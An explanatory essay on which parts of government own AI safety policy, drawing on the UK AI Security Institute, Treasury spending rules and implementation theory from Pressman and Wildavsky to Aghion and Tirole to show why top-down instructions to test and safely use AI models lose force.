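# Who owns AI safety policy inside government departments

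## What it means for a department to own an AI safety policy

AI safety policy is public policy on the harm AI can cause when people misuse a system, when a system fails at an important task, or when people lose control of one. Governments began to treat it as a separate subject around 2023. In November of that year Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The idea came out of his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI.

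A prime minister can announce an AI safety policy in one speech, but officials have to carry it out, often for years after that prime minister has left office. Most of these officials work in line departments, which are ministries with their own minister, budget and field of policy. A smaller number work at the centre of government, in the offices that serve the head of government and coordinate the line departments. In Britain these are No 10 and the Cabinet Office, and in the United States the White House.

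A named part of the civil service owns a policy when it answers for that policy, has the money, staff and authority to carry it out, and has a stake in its success. Leadership backing means visible and continuing support from ministers (political backing) or the most senior officials (administrative backing). An outsider can roughly check for ownership by looking for a responsible minister, a named official, a budget line, staff posts, authority to decide, and people who use the results.

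### Testing models and using them safely

Two sorts of AI safety policy need owners. The first is testing and advising on the most capable models that AI companies make, which usually falls to a single specialist body. In Britain that body is AISI, which was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said AISI would evaluate models, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. DSIT also argued that only governments can run the evaluations that bear on national security, because testers need very sensitive knowledge.

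Every department also has to make sure that its own use of AI is safe. If a welfare department wants a language model to summarise claimants' letters, someone there must check that the summaries are accurate, decide which cases a person has to read in full, and know how to switch the system off. A specialist body can supply methods and warnings, but it can't do this work for the whole state, because so much of the danger depends on how each department uses AI. In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, told each agency to name its own chief AI officer.

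In Britain, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, AI adoption across the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). But the welfare department still runs its own system, and the department's head still answers for the money spent on it.

### From a speech to a routine

Suppose a prime minister says in a speech that Britain will test advanced AI models before the state relies on them. Doing so would require both sorts of policy, because specialists would have to test the models and departments would have to wait for the results.

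To own an AI safety policy, a department first needs a minister responsible for it. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), the rulebook for British public spending, the minister in charge of a department determines its policies, divides responsibilities among junior ministers and chooses what to delegate to officials. Until the prime minister instructs one of these ministers to carry out the policy, nobody below No 10 has to explain to Parliament why testing hasn't started. Peter Kyle accepted that duty for the AI Security Institute as technology secretary in 2025, when he promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses informed of its work. Responsibility has since become less clear, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds his post jointly across the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble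 risk UK tech ambition?* reported in July 2026. A joint post can help a minister work across departments, but each of the two departments can also expect the other to pay.

The department also needs a named official whose job is testing. Its permanent head, usually called the permanent secretary, is a career civil servant who serves whichever minister arrives. That person answers for everything the department does and can't give any one instruction steady attention, so the job has to go to someone more junior. In Britain, large programmes have a senior responsible owner, a named official answerable for delivering the programme. HM Treasury gives these officials a special position when they run a project in the government's major projects portfolio. The government publishes their appointment letters, and they explain their own decisions to parliamentary committees. They may also tell a committee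 when a minister or official stepped in and changed the project's cost or timetable.

A testing programme might well be too small for that portfolio, in which case the nearest thing is a director whose name outsiders can find. AISI has two, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote publicly to the prime minister about AI risk in November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). A name doesn't guarantee a prompt answer. A parliamentary committee asked AISI for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date in the parliamentary recess. The committee knew whom to chase, and it wrote again with a deadline and copied in the minister for AI, as its letter on the UK Parliament website shows.

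A policy announced in a speech meets the most resistance when it needs money. HM Treasury sets five conditions for spending: the department needs room in its multi-year budget, Parliament's approval for the year, the Treasury's consent, legal power to act, and assurance that the plan meets the standards its accounting officer must uphold. Several of these are clearance points, where a separate person or office must agree before a policy can proceed. Departments can spend up to set limits without asking the Treasury, but they always need its consent for anything novel or contentious, however small. A plan to test frontier AI models would very likely have counted as novel in 2023. Ministers also won't collectively agree to a proposal that costs money unless Treasury ministers are content with it. The prime minister's authority doesn't remove any of these requirements.

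Most significant new policies that ministers intend to last need their own act of Parliament before a department spends anything on delivering them. With its explicit consent, HM Treasury allows an exception for a service that lasts no more than two years in total or costs no more than £2.75 million a year. The two years are not a grace period for a permanent service. If one post costs £100,000 a year with overheads (an assumption, and probably a low one for AI researchers), £2.75 million pays for 27 people and no computing. The taskforce that became AISI started with £100 million. A serious testing programme therefore has to rely on a power the department already holds, such as a power to fund research, or wait for legislation. These are the rules as of June 2025, and the Treasury has since issued a letter on reforms to spending control, listed in its *DAO letters* index.

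A budget line can also be conditional. DSIT promised to keep AISI's funding at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed that much public money. Even with that condition, the commitment is stronger than most new units get.

The department then has to use the money to create posts and fill them. DSIT started AISI with the taskforce's existing researchers and planned to borrow others from companies and civil society groups. It also gave AISI priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, since testers can't do much with a large model without computing power.

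Part of the authority a department needs is access to the models it tests. DSIT acknowledged in AISI's founding paper that the institute's work would depend on access, which the leading companies had pledged to give. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to two models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This secondhand report doesn't establish a settled change of practice, but it fits what the founding paper implied, that a company can stop giving access when it rests on a pledge.

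Someone must also have the authority to act on a bad result. For the invented instruction, this means authority over departments more than over companies, since the state, as a customer, can make testing a term of the contract or decline to buy. But if a department can read a worrying test report and deploy the model anyway, without asking anyone, the testers have only given advice. The instruction must therefore require the department to get an official's agreement before deploying the model.

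Finally, the invented policy needs specific users, such as the official in the welfare department who can't sign the contract until the report arrives. DSIT named policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public as recipients of AISI's findings, but these groups might find the findings interesting without depending on them. Users who depend on the findings are also the best visible sign of a stake in the policy's success, which is the part of ownership that is hardest to observe directly. If testing stopped and no department's work suffered, few officials would have a reason to defend the testing budget.

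Once all this is in place, the process is routine. A department tells the testers which model it wants and for what purpose. They obtain access, run the tests and report by a fixed date. A named official then approves the use, refuses it or sets conditions. When the supplier changes the model, the department sends it back for testing.

### The offices behind the routine

The role of accounting officer gives one official a personal reason to care whether a policy is workable. The Treasury appoints each department's permanent head to the role. *Public spending* (2021), the government's short guide to the system, describes the accounting officer as the person whom Parliament calls to account for an organisation's resources. Spending must meet four standards: regularity (keeping within the rules), propriety (high standards of public conduct), value for money, and feasibility.

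An accounting officer who thinks a policy fails one of these standards and can't be fixed must ask the minister for a written direction to proceed. If the minister gives one, the official obeys "without further ado", in HM Treasury's words, and sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the state's chief auditor. The direction is normally then published. The official therefore can't veto the minister's choice, but can make the minister take public responsibility for it. A vague instruction to test AI models is especially open to challenge on feasibility, because that standard covers whether the department can deliver on time with the resources it has.

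A department funds and oversees an arm's-length body but does not run it day to day. The body has its own accounting officer, usually its chief executive, and a framework document that sets out what the parent department controls. HM Treasury requires a department to have the legal powers in place before it sets up a new public body. AISI has instead been part of a department. Outsiders can mistake which one, because in late November 2026 the footer of AISI's website still placed it in DSIT, four months after it had left.

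American government has counterparts for some of these offices and only approximations for others.

| British office | What the holder or body does | Nearest American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Minister in charge of a department | Sets its policy and answers to Parliament | Cabinet secretary, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
| Permanent head | Runs the department under successive ministers | None exact; the deputy secretary often manages the department but is a political appointee |
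| Accounting officer | Answers personally to Parliament for spending | None exact; the agency head and chief financial officer share the task |
| Senior responsible owner | Answers for delivering one programme | Program manager |
| Arm's-length body | Does a defined job at a distance from ministers | Independent agency or, closer in, a bureau inside a department |
| Treasury, as controller of spending | Consents to departments' spending | Office of Management and Budget, within limits that Congress sets |

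American departments have no permanent head, and this matters most for ownership. When a new president takes office, a department usually loses several layers of leadership at once, and the career officials who could keep a policy going are lower in the hierarchy.

### Backing without ownership, and ownership without backing

Sunak's case shows the limits of personal support. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviews former ministers' new jobs called him the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It also said that a prime minister answers for the government's decisions but could not be involved in all their detail. After the first day, the invented instruction consists mostly of such detail.

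A policy can have political backing without a department that owns it. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies that make the most powerful AI models. In August 2026 the commentator oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging the government to keep that promise. The delay could mean that no department had the means or the wish to carry it out. It could equally mean that ministers had lost enthusiasm for the idea, in which case the political backing had gone too.

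A team can also function without a senior champion, though this is less visible because people don't make speeches about it. The Treasury Officer of Accounts is a small Treasury team that keeps the register of accounting officers, advises departments and issues letters changing the spending rules. The officer or a deputy attends every hearing of the Public Accounts Committee. The team has a remit, recognised authority and regular users, and its routine does not depend on a prime minister's enthusiasm. An AI testing team could become similarly established. It would keep working under an indifferent minister, at least until the next budget round, when it would need someone senior to argue for it.

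For some policies, ministers and a body with its own staff share the work. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The statement also gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards. A cabinet committee, which is a meeting of ministers, can settle disputes and show that the prime minister cares, while a body that already has staff does the drafting.

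### Why these policies are hard to place

Neither sort of AI safety policy fits inside one ministry's field. In April 2026, the technology secretary and a Cabinet Office minister both signed a warning to business leaders about AI-assisted cyber attacks (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). That month, two senior financial regulators published a reply to three departments that had jointly written to them about AI in finance (Breeden and Woods, *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*, 2026). Burnham's government gave this spread as its reason for breaking up DSIT, stating that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" (reported in Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). The observation is fair, but it leaves open who has to act when a model fails a test, and when every department shares a subject, each can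 easily treat it as a low priority.

Specialists are scarce as well. The people who can test a frontier model can also work for the companies that build them, and government has trouble matching the pay. It also spreads its experts thinly. The Star reported that in May 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that in September she became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Having one person in both places may help coordination, but if she resigned, both roles would be vacant. Raconteur reported that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The shortage is probably worse for safe use,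 since every department needs somebody who understands both the model and the service it will run in, and a central team of experts can't take part in every decision.

The Cabinet Office says it leads on AI adoption across the civil service as well as housing AISI. The AI Taskforce, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is responsible for driving the government's AI strategy and unlocking growth, prosperity and the transformation of public services. DSIT argued in 2023 that safety and adoption support each other, because safer AI would make wider use possible. That may be right in the long term, since a department that wants AI in its services has every reason to avoid a public failure. But the two aims can conflict in the short term, when a test result would delay a system that a minister has already counted towards savings, or embarrass a company that another part of government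 wants to invest in Britain. If the testers and the people with the adoption target answer to the same permanent head, that official can settle the matter privately, and Parliament may never learn that there was a disagreement.

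## Theories of why instructions from the top lose force

In the early 1970s, political scientists began to study the gap between what governments order and what officials deliver. They asked why programmes with money, a legal basis and public support so often produced little. Economists later asked why an official would work hard on a decision that somebody else can overturn. Neither group had AI in mind, but a prime minister's instruction to test AI models passes through the same sort of offices as the programmes they studied.

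### The Oakland programme

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) follows one federal programme from its announcement to its poor results. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, an agency in the US Department of Commerce, promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works, the largest of which were an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. The agency hoped these would create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed members of minority groups, and it required the firms that benefited to plan how to hire them. Three years later it had spent about $3 million, and very few of the jobs existed.

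Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the Oakland jobs programme's problems on the "complexity of joint action". Nobody had sabotaged the programme, and almost everyone involved said they wanted more jobs in the city. In *The EDA in Oakland*, a later review of their book, Laurence O'Toole recounts their view that most programmes involve many participants and approvals, and that agreements need upkeep after people reach them. People who share an aim can still hold up the work because they have promised their time to another project, prefer their own programme, or are waiting for a third party who feels no urgency. Some agree wholeheartedly but have no power to help.

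The programme had also started with strong backing from leadership but little ownership. Eugene Foley, the agency's head, had chosen Oakland himself and ran the project through a special team that reported to him and bypassed the usual hierarchy. He resigned within the year, and Oakland became one more task for the agency's ordinary offices, which had not asked for it.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points. Many required several bodies to agree, which brought the total to 70 clearances. Their calculation assumes that every clearance has the same chance of approval, p, that the decisions are independent, and that a single refusal stops the programme. The chance of passing n clearances is then pⁿ. With 70 clearances, the programme has a 49% chance of getting through if each approval is 99% likely, and less than a one in a thousand chance if each is 90% likely.

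A testing programme for AI models would face fewer obstacles than Oakland did, but it could still need a dozen clearances. The responsible minister, the department's finance director, its lawyers, its accounting officer, the Treasury, other cabinet ministers and Parliament might all have to agree. Recruiters and security vetters have to approve the new staff. A company has to give access to its model, and the department that wants to use the model and that department's minister both have to agree to wait for the results. If each of these 12 is 90% likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹², or 28%. With five clearances, it would be 59%.

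A policy can fail even when nearly everyone supports it. A prime minister who phoned all 12 people would hear support from 10 or 11 of them, on average, and could easily conclude that the matter was settled.

The calculation also applies to AI safety tests, because a test is another clearance point for the department that wants to use the model. If a department needs 11 approvals for a new AI service and has a 90% chance of getting each one, it has a 31% chance of getting them all. Adding a safety test with the same odds lowers this to 28%. The difference is small, but it may not seem so to officials who have spent a year collecting approvals, and they have a reason to describe their system as something the testing rule doesn't cover.

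### What a second attempt is worth

Elinor Bowen, a political scientist, replied in 1982 that officials who are refused ask again, often with a better offer. If a second request also has a 90% chance, and its outcome doesn't depend on the first, the chance of getting a yes within two tries is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9), or 99%. The chance of getting all 12 clearances is then 0.99¹², or 89%, compared with 28% if officials ask only once at each step.

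Bowen also considered other tactics. An official can package several clearances and negotiate them together. If 12 clearances become four packages, and each package still has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 66%. Bargaining over a package may be harder, because a person who objects to one item can hold up the rest. At 80% per package, the overall chance falls to 41%. An official can also try to start a bandwagon by going first to the people whose agreement will sway others. If the first four clearances have a 90% chance each and their agreement lifts the remaining eight to 98% each, the overall chance is 56%. Or the official can shrink the policy until fewer people need to approve it, though a testing programme loses much of its purpose if it gives up access to unreleased models to avoid an argument with companies.

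The 89% depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the Treasury refused the first request because it thinks the programme is bad value, it will probably refuse the same request a month later. If a second try succeeds only half the time, each clearance has a 95% chance of success and the whole programme has a 54% chance, well above 28% but far below 89%. Bargaining matters because it changes the request, which gives the other side a reason to change its answer.

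Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and questioned whether anyone should use these figures at all. He tested how sensitive the result was to its assumptions and found no empirical basis for the range of probabilities. With 12 clearances, the programme has a 7% chance of success if each clearance is 80% likely and an 89% chance if each is 99% likely, so an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing a plausible-looking number. Alexander also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies, and that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another. For example, a department has a reason to agree to another department's request if it will need that department's cooperation later.

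Alexander's criticism is right about the numbers, and nobody should quote 28% as a real AI programme's chance of success. But more clearances still make a policy more fragile, and persistence still repairs much of the damage. Persistence depends on ownership, because somebody has to make Bowen's second request. With 12 clearances at 90%, an official can expect about 1.2 first refusals, so the extra work is modest. But it arrives months after the announcement, when No 10 has moved on to other things. It then falls to whoever still has the policy in their job description, and if nobody does, the first refusal is final.

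### Control from the top

Early researchers mostly studied implementation from the position of the person giving the order. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn held that implementation starts only after earlier decisions have set the goals and either the legislature has passed a law and somebody has committed the funds, or a court has issued a decree. By this definition, a prime minister's speech about testing AI models doesn't start implementation, and many "implementation failures" in AI policy would be cases where implementation never began.

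Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian produced the best-known list of conditions for success around 1980. They thought a law should set clear and consistent objectives and rest on a sound theory of cause and effect, so that following it produces the intended result. It should give the work to a sympathetic agency with enough money and legal authority, and leave few points at which others can block it. The officials in charge need commitment and skill. Interest groups, legislators and the chief executive must keep supporting the programme, and economic or political changes must not undermine it before it has had time to work.

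Most of the conditions on this list describe ownership and leadership backing, and Sabatier and Mazmanian wanted both. The exception is the condition about cause and effect, which may be the hardest for AI safety policy to meet. A government can order its testers to check whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, and the testers can carry out the order perfectly, but the public is safer only if the results reliably predict how the model behaves in use.

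Montjoy and O'Toole, in *Toward a Theory of Policy Implementation*, tried to predict from a policy itself whether it would be hard to carry out. They sorted instructions by whether they were specific and whether they came with new resources. A specific instruction with new money is the least likely to run into trouble, because the agency knows what to do and can hire people to do it. A vague instruction with new money lets the agency's managers decide what the policy means. Without new money, a specific instruction has to compete with existing work, and a vague one tends to disappear into existing routines, since any department can claim it was already doing something similar. "Departments should use AI safely" is vague and unfunded unless it comes with a procedure and a budget.

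An obvious objection to the top-down approach is that its conditions are very hard to meet together. Legislators often agree on a law only because its wording is loose enough for both sides to accept, so a minister who follows the sound advice to write clear objectives may have no majority. The approach can also become circular if researchers attribute a programme's success to its officials' commitment and then infer that commitment from the success. They can avoid this by measuring commitment beforehand, for instance by counting posts and money.

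### Starting from the front line

In his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion. They always have more cases than time, so they invent routines and shortcuts, and decide which rules to apply strictly and which to ignore. These habits can persist even when a minister changes the rules. Lipsky argued that they effectively become public policy because they are what citizens experience.

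The welfare department that wants a language model to summarise claimants' letters shows how this could work. Its written rule might be that a caseworker checks every summary against the letter. If the department also expects each caseworker to finish 40 cases a day, most will read the letter only when the summary looks odd, and they may miss summaries that look normal but leave out something important. They aren't defying the rule, but managers measure only how many cases they finish. Checking only the odd-looking summaries then becomes the office's AI safety policy in practice, although nobody in the Cabinet Office wrote it.

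Benny Hjern turned the same shift into a research method. Working with David Porter and later with Chris Hull, he first asked the people dealing with a problem locally what they were trying to do, what got in the way and whom they contacted for help. He then followed these contacts outwards and upwards. The resulting map often cut across several organisations and left out parts of the agency officially in charge. The method also let researchers ask how much of a good result came from the central government's programme, and Hjern and his colleagues often gave more credit to the skill of local people. A researcher who starts with the law and works down would have trouble seeing this, because every success looks like a result of the law.

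The book *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) states that policies offer guidance on what should happen, but problems are solved only when people behave differently.

The bottom-up school can exaggerate the freedom of front-line staff, who work within budgets, laws and targets set by their superiors. It also tends to treat their departures from the rules as wise adaptation. That may be true when a caseworker ignores a foolish form, but a caseworker who skips a safety check to meet a target creates the danger the check was meant to prevent. Front-line staff are also harder to hold to account, because voters can't remove them as they can, at least in principle, remove a minister.

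In AI policy, the top-down conditions fit model testing fairly well, because the director of a single specialist body can know what most of its staff are doing. For the safe use of AI, Lipsky's description fits much better, because safe use depends on thousands of people across dozens of departments. A head of government who issues the same kind of instruction for both will probably be disappointed by the results on safe use.

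### Ambiguity and conflict

By the 1990s the two schools had accumulated long lists of factors that affect implementation. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) groups them under five headings: the content of the policy, its context, the commitment of those who carry it out, their capacity, and the support of clients and coalitions. The grouping made the lists easier to use, but a minister would still have to work out which factor matters most in a given case.

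Matland offered an answer the same year in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, arguing that the two schools had mostly been looking at different kinds of policy, and that a researcher can work out what to look for from two properties of a policy, ambiguity and conflict. Ambiguity is how unclear the goals are or how little anyone knows about the means of reaching them. Conflict is how far the organisations involved disagree because their interests clash. Each can be high or low, which gives four cells. The table below uses invented examples to place two AI policies, a mandate to test advanced models and a rule on departments' own use of AI, in all four cells, because small changes in wording and circumstances can move either policy from one cell to another.

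| Matland's cell | What mainly decides the result | AI testing mandate | Rule on departmental AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative (low ambiguity, low conflict) | Resources | Testers run an agreed set of tests, and companies willingly provide access | Every department enters its AI systems in a register on a standard form |
| Political (low ambiguity, high conflict) | Power | The state may not buy a model that fails a stated test, and companies and the business minister object | A department must switch off a system that fails a check, although it has already counted the savings |
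| Experimental (high ambiguity, low conflict) | Local conditions and who takes part | Everyone wants to detect dangerous abilities, but nobody is sure how to measure them | Departments accept that people should review AI decisions, and each has to work out what a useful review looks like |
| Symbolic (high ambiguity, high conflict) | The strength of local coalitions | Ministers promise that models will be "safe" while companies, regulators and departments dispute what that means | Departments must use AI "responsibly" and also meet a savings target |

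In the administrative cell, the centre has the information, money and sanctions it needs, orders pass down the hierarchy, and results are much the same everywhere. When such a policy fails, the likely cause is a shortage of staff or funds. In the political cell, people understand the order but some don't want to obey it, so extra staff won't help much. Leadership backing matters most because someone needs enough power to impose the policy or enough money to buy agreement.

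Policies in the experimental cell need patience, because different offices try different things and such a policy is worth having only if somebody collects the results and learns from them. Symbolic policies depend on whoever is strong locally. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016) used the same distinction to study Greek higher education. Political power settled the outcome where goals were clear but bitterly contested, and the strength of local coalitions settled it where goals were both contested and unclear.

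Britain's testing programme probably began in the experimental cell, because companies had volunteered access, most people accepted the aim, and testing methods were immature. It would move into the political cell as soon as a bad result could lose a company a contract or a minister a project. The usual advice to "clarify the policy" can backfire because vagueness often keeps people together. Matland noted that making goals explicit can bring out disagreements that the vague wording had concealed. A minister who replaces "use AI responsibly" with "switch off any system that fails this check" has moved the policy from symbolic to political, and will need considerably more support from No 10.

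The order in which a government does these things also matters. *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation* applied Matland's model to the New Care Models programme in the English health service, where it was difficult to balance locally developed approaches against central solutions and to decide which should come first. For AI use, a government might sensibly let several departments experiment with human review for a year and then standardise whatever worked, though this requires a team that will still exist at the end of the year.

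The boundaries between Matland's cells are less clear in practice, because ambiguity and conflict are matters of degree and people in the same meeting may disagree about how much of either there is. The model also does little to explain why an official would put effort into carrying out a policy, whichever cell the policy is in.

### Why authority raises effort

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, actual control over it. The two often belong to different people. In their example, a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. A superior who knows little about a subject usually approves what the better-informed subordinate proposes, because overruling it blindly could lead to something worse.

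In their model, a superior and an official must choose among several options, such as ways of testing an AI system. The options all look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that nobody would choose at random. The two investigate separately. The official cares about the choice for reasons that may include professional pride, career prospects or dislike of extra work.

A simplified version shows how authority changes the official's effort:

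- The superior finds a workable option with probability E, which stays fixed.
- The official finds one with probability e, which is also the measure of the official's effort. That effort costs e²/2, so each extra bit is more tiring than the last.
- The official gains b if the official's own preferred option goes ahead.
- If the superior's preferred option goes ahead, the official gains ab on average, where a is between 0 and 1. A high a means that the two usually want the same thing.

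Suppose first that the superior has formal authority. With probability E she finds her own option and imposes it, whatever the official has found. Otherwise, with probability 1 − E, she accepts the official's proposal if there is one. The official's expected gain is

E × ab + (1 − E) × eb − e²/2.

The first term doesn't depend on the official's effort. A little more effort adds b(1 − E) through the second term and costs e through the third. The official stops working harder when these are equal, so effort is

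e = b(1 − E).

Now suppose that the official has formal authority. An official who finds an option adopts it and gains b. An official who finds nothing takes the superior's suggestion, if she has one. The expected gain is

eb + (1 − e) × E × ab − e²/2.

More effort still brings b, but it also gives up the chance of falling back on the superior's suggestion, which is worth aEb on average. Effort is therefore

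e = b − aEb = b(1 − aE).

If b = 0.8, E = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the official's effort is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 without authority and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 with it, which is 50% more. The official works harder with authority because the superior can no longer discard the work. Pay doesn't affect this because Aghion and Tirole assumed that the official doesn't respond to money, which is a fair approximation for a civil service with fixed salaries.

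The gap between the two levels of effort is bE(1 − a). If the superior and the official always want the same thing, a is 1 and the gap is zero, because the official loses nothing by being overruled. If the superior never investigates, E is 0 and the gap is also zero, because she always accepts the official's proposal and the official already has real authority. Delegation therefore increases effort most when superiors are well informed, inclined to interfere, and likely to want something different from what the official wants.

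In the full model, the superior also chooses how hard to investigate. She investigates less after delegating because what she learns will matter less often. This leads the official to work even harder, so holding the superior's effort (E) fixed understates the effect of delegation on the official's effort.

A prime minister is usually too busy to investigate testing methods, so AI testers probably have plenty of real authority over them, whoever has formal authority. The superiors who know enough to interfere are closer to the testers, such as an adviser at No 10 with a technical background or a permanent secretary who is also in charge of AI adoption. A busy head of government who hires a clever AI adviser may unintentionally discourage the officials who were already doing the work.

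The model covers initiative, where nobody knows the right answer at the start. Aghion and Tirole contrasted it with monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like and closer supervision makes people behave better. The distinction matters for AI safety, which involves both kinds of work. Designing a new test for dangerous abilities is initiative, and interference from above may reduce effort. Checking whether a department sent its system for testing before using it is monitoring, and more attention from above should increase compliance. The argument for giving officials authority over test design therefore does not justify leaving departments unsupervised on whether they submit their systems for testing.

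In the model, an official without formal authority wants the superior to be better informed only if a is greater than e, that is, if the superior's preferred option is worth more to the official, on average, than the chance of getting the official's own. With the numbers above, a is 0.5 and effort without authority is 0.4, so the official has a reason to pass information up. If a fell to 0.3 and effort stayed at 0.4, the official would do better to keep quiet. An official with formal authority always gains from a better-informed superior, who can help but can't overrule. If this is right, testers whose interests differ a good deal from their minister's will report early doubts more freely when the minister can't use the reports to take over their decisions.

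Aghion and Tirole also saw that having several superiors can help an official if all of them must agree before any can intervene, because each added superior then makes the official harder to stop. They gave oversight by several ministries as an example. This is compatible with Pressman and Wildavsky's result, which applies when several ministries must all agree before the official can start, so that each is another clearance point. A body shared by two departments could be under either rule, and its founding documents ought to specify which.

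The main result has an exception, which a referee raised and Aghion and Tirole accepted. Suppose the official already knows of a comfortable option that is bad for the superior, such as carrying on as before. An official with authority can fall back on it, and so has less reason to look for anything better. If the comfortable option is worth 0.5 to the official, effort with authority becomes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, below the 0.4 the official would have put in without authority. Aghion and Tirole's remedy was to rule out the bad option beforehand. In AI policy, that could mean letting a department choose how to check a system while forbidding it to use an unchecked one.

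All of this is theory, and researchers have since tested the effect of autonomy on real officials in field experiments.

### Why officials learn a subject

Aghion and Tirole explain how hard an official works on one decision. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why a civil servant would spend years becoming an expert. A government can't order its officials to understand AI models, and much of what they need to know is worth more inside government than outside it. An official may spend a year learning how a department buys software, which clauses its lawyers accept and who can stop a contract, but no AI company will pay much for that knowledge.

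Their model divides officials into two types. "Zealots" care about the policy, and "slackers" care only about what the job pays them. The legislature, which can't see who is which, decides how much discretion to allow by setting a range within which the official may choose. The result depends on the official's choice and on events nobody controls. An expert knows what the events are and can adjust the policy to suit, while a novice has to guess. In AI testing, such an event might be an unexpected ability in a new model.

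The official first decides whether to acquire expertise, which takes effort, and later whether to stay in government or leave for a job that pays more. Staying offers a slacker less money and nothing else of value, so the slacker leaves and never acquires the expertise. A zealot may acquire it and stay, but only with enough discretion to use it. Without discretion, an expert has to do the same thing as a novice, so the effort of learning is wasted.

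Secure employment matters as well. Suppose that acquiring expertise takes 5 units of effort, and that using it is worth 3 units in each of two periods to an official who cares about the policy. If the official has a probability q of keeping the job for the second period, the expected benefit is 3 + 3q, which exceeds 5 only when q is above two-thirds. (These numbers are invented and ignore the difference in pay, which would raise the threshold.) An official who doesn't care about the policy gains nothing at any value of q. Frequent reorganisation lowers q, so the model predicts the departures that Ian Hogarth warned of. It also suggests that the damage starts earlier, when officials who foresee a reorganisation decide not to learn the subject. The model covers only the security of a person's job, not how far the legal form of a public body protects the whole organisation.

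Gailmard and Patty's model has only two stable outcomes. In the first, a "regime of clerkship", the legislature grants no discretion, nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves early. In the second, "politicised competence", officials who care about the policy become experts and stay, and the legislature gives them more discretion as they do. The traditional ideal of neutral competence, in which disinterested experts carry out whatever elected leaders want, doesn't occur in the model, because people who are indifferent to the policy have no reason to become experts.

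When many potential officials care about a subject, each has less reason to stay, because whoever leaves can rely on a successor who also cares. Gailmard and Patty describe expert administration as a kind of public good among these "zealots". An AI safety team with many idealistic applicants might therefore lose more people than its popularity suggests, particularly if companies offer its staff much higher salaries.

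The model fits AI less well in one respect. Gailmard and Patty assumed that expertise doesn't raise an official's outside salary so much that even slackers would want it. That seems safe for knowledge of government procurement, but it may well be false for skill in testing frontier models, since the companies that build the models want the same people. A slacker might join a government testing team, learn to test models at public expense, and leave for one of those companies. Gailmard and Patty's results require only some of an official's expertise to be specific to government, so they would still apply to knowledge of how to get a test result acted on, but they are a poor guide to who learns to run the tests.

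### What elected leaders give up

In both models the superior gives up some control over policy in return for effort and expertise. With the same numbers as before, suppose that the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model gains 1 from her own preferred option and s from the official's, where s is between 0 and 1. If she keeps authority, she finds her option half the time and otherwise accepts whatever the official, whose effort is 0.4, has found. Her expected gain is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4 × s), or 0.5 + 0.2s. If she delegates, the official's effort rises to 0.6, and she gets her own option only when she has found it and the official has found nothing. Her expected gain is then 0.6s + (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.2 + 0.6s.

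Delegating benefits the minister only when s, the value to her of the official's choices relative to her own, is above 0.75. If the official's choices are worth 90% as much to her as her own, delegating raises her gain from 0.68 to 0.74. If they are worth half as much, the official works much harder but the policy is worse by the minister's own standards, and her gain falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

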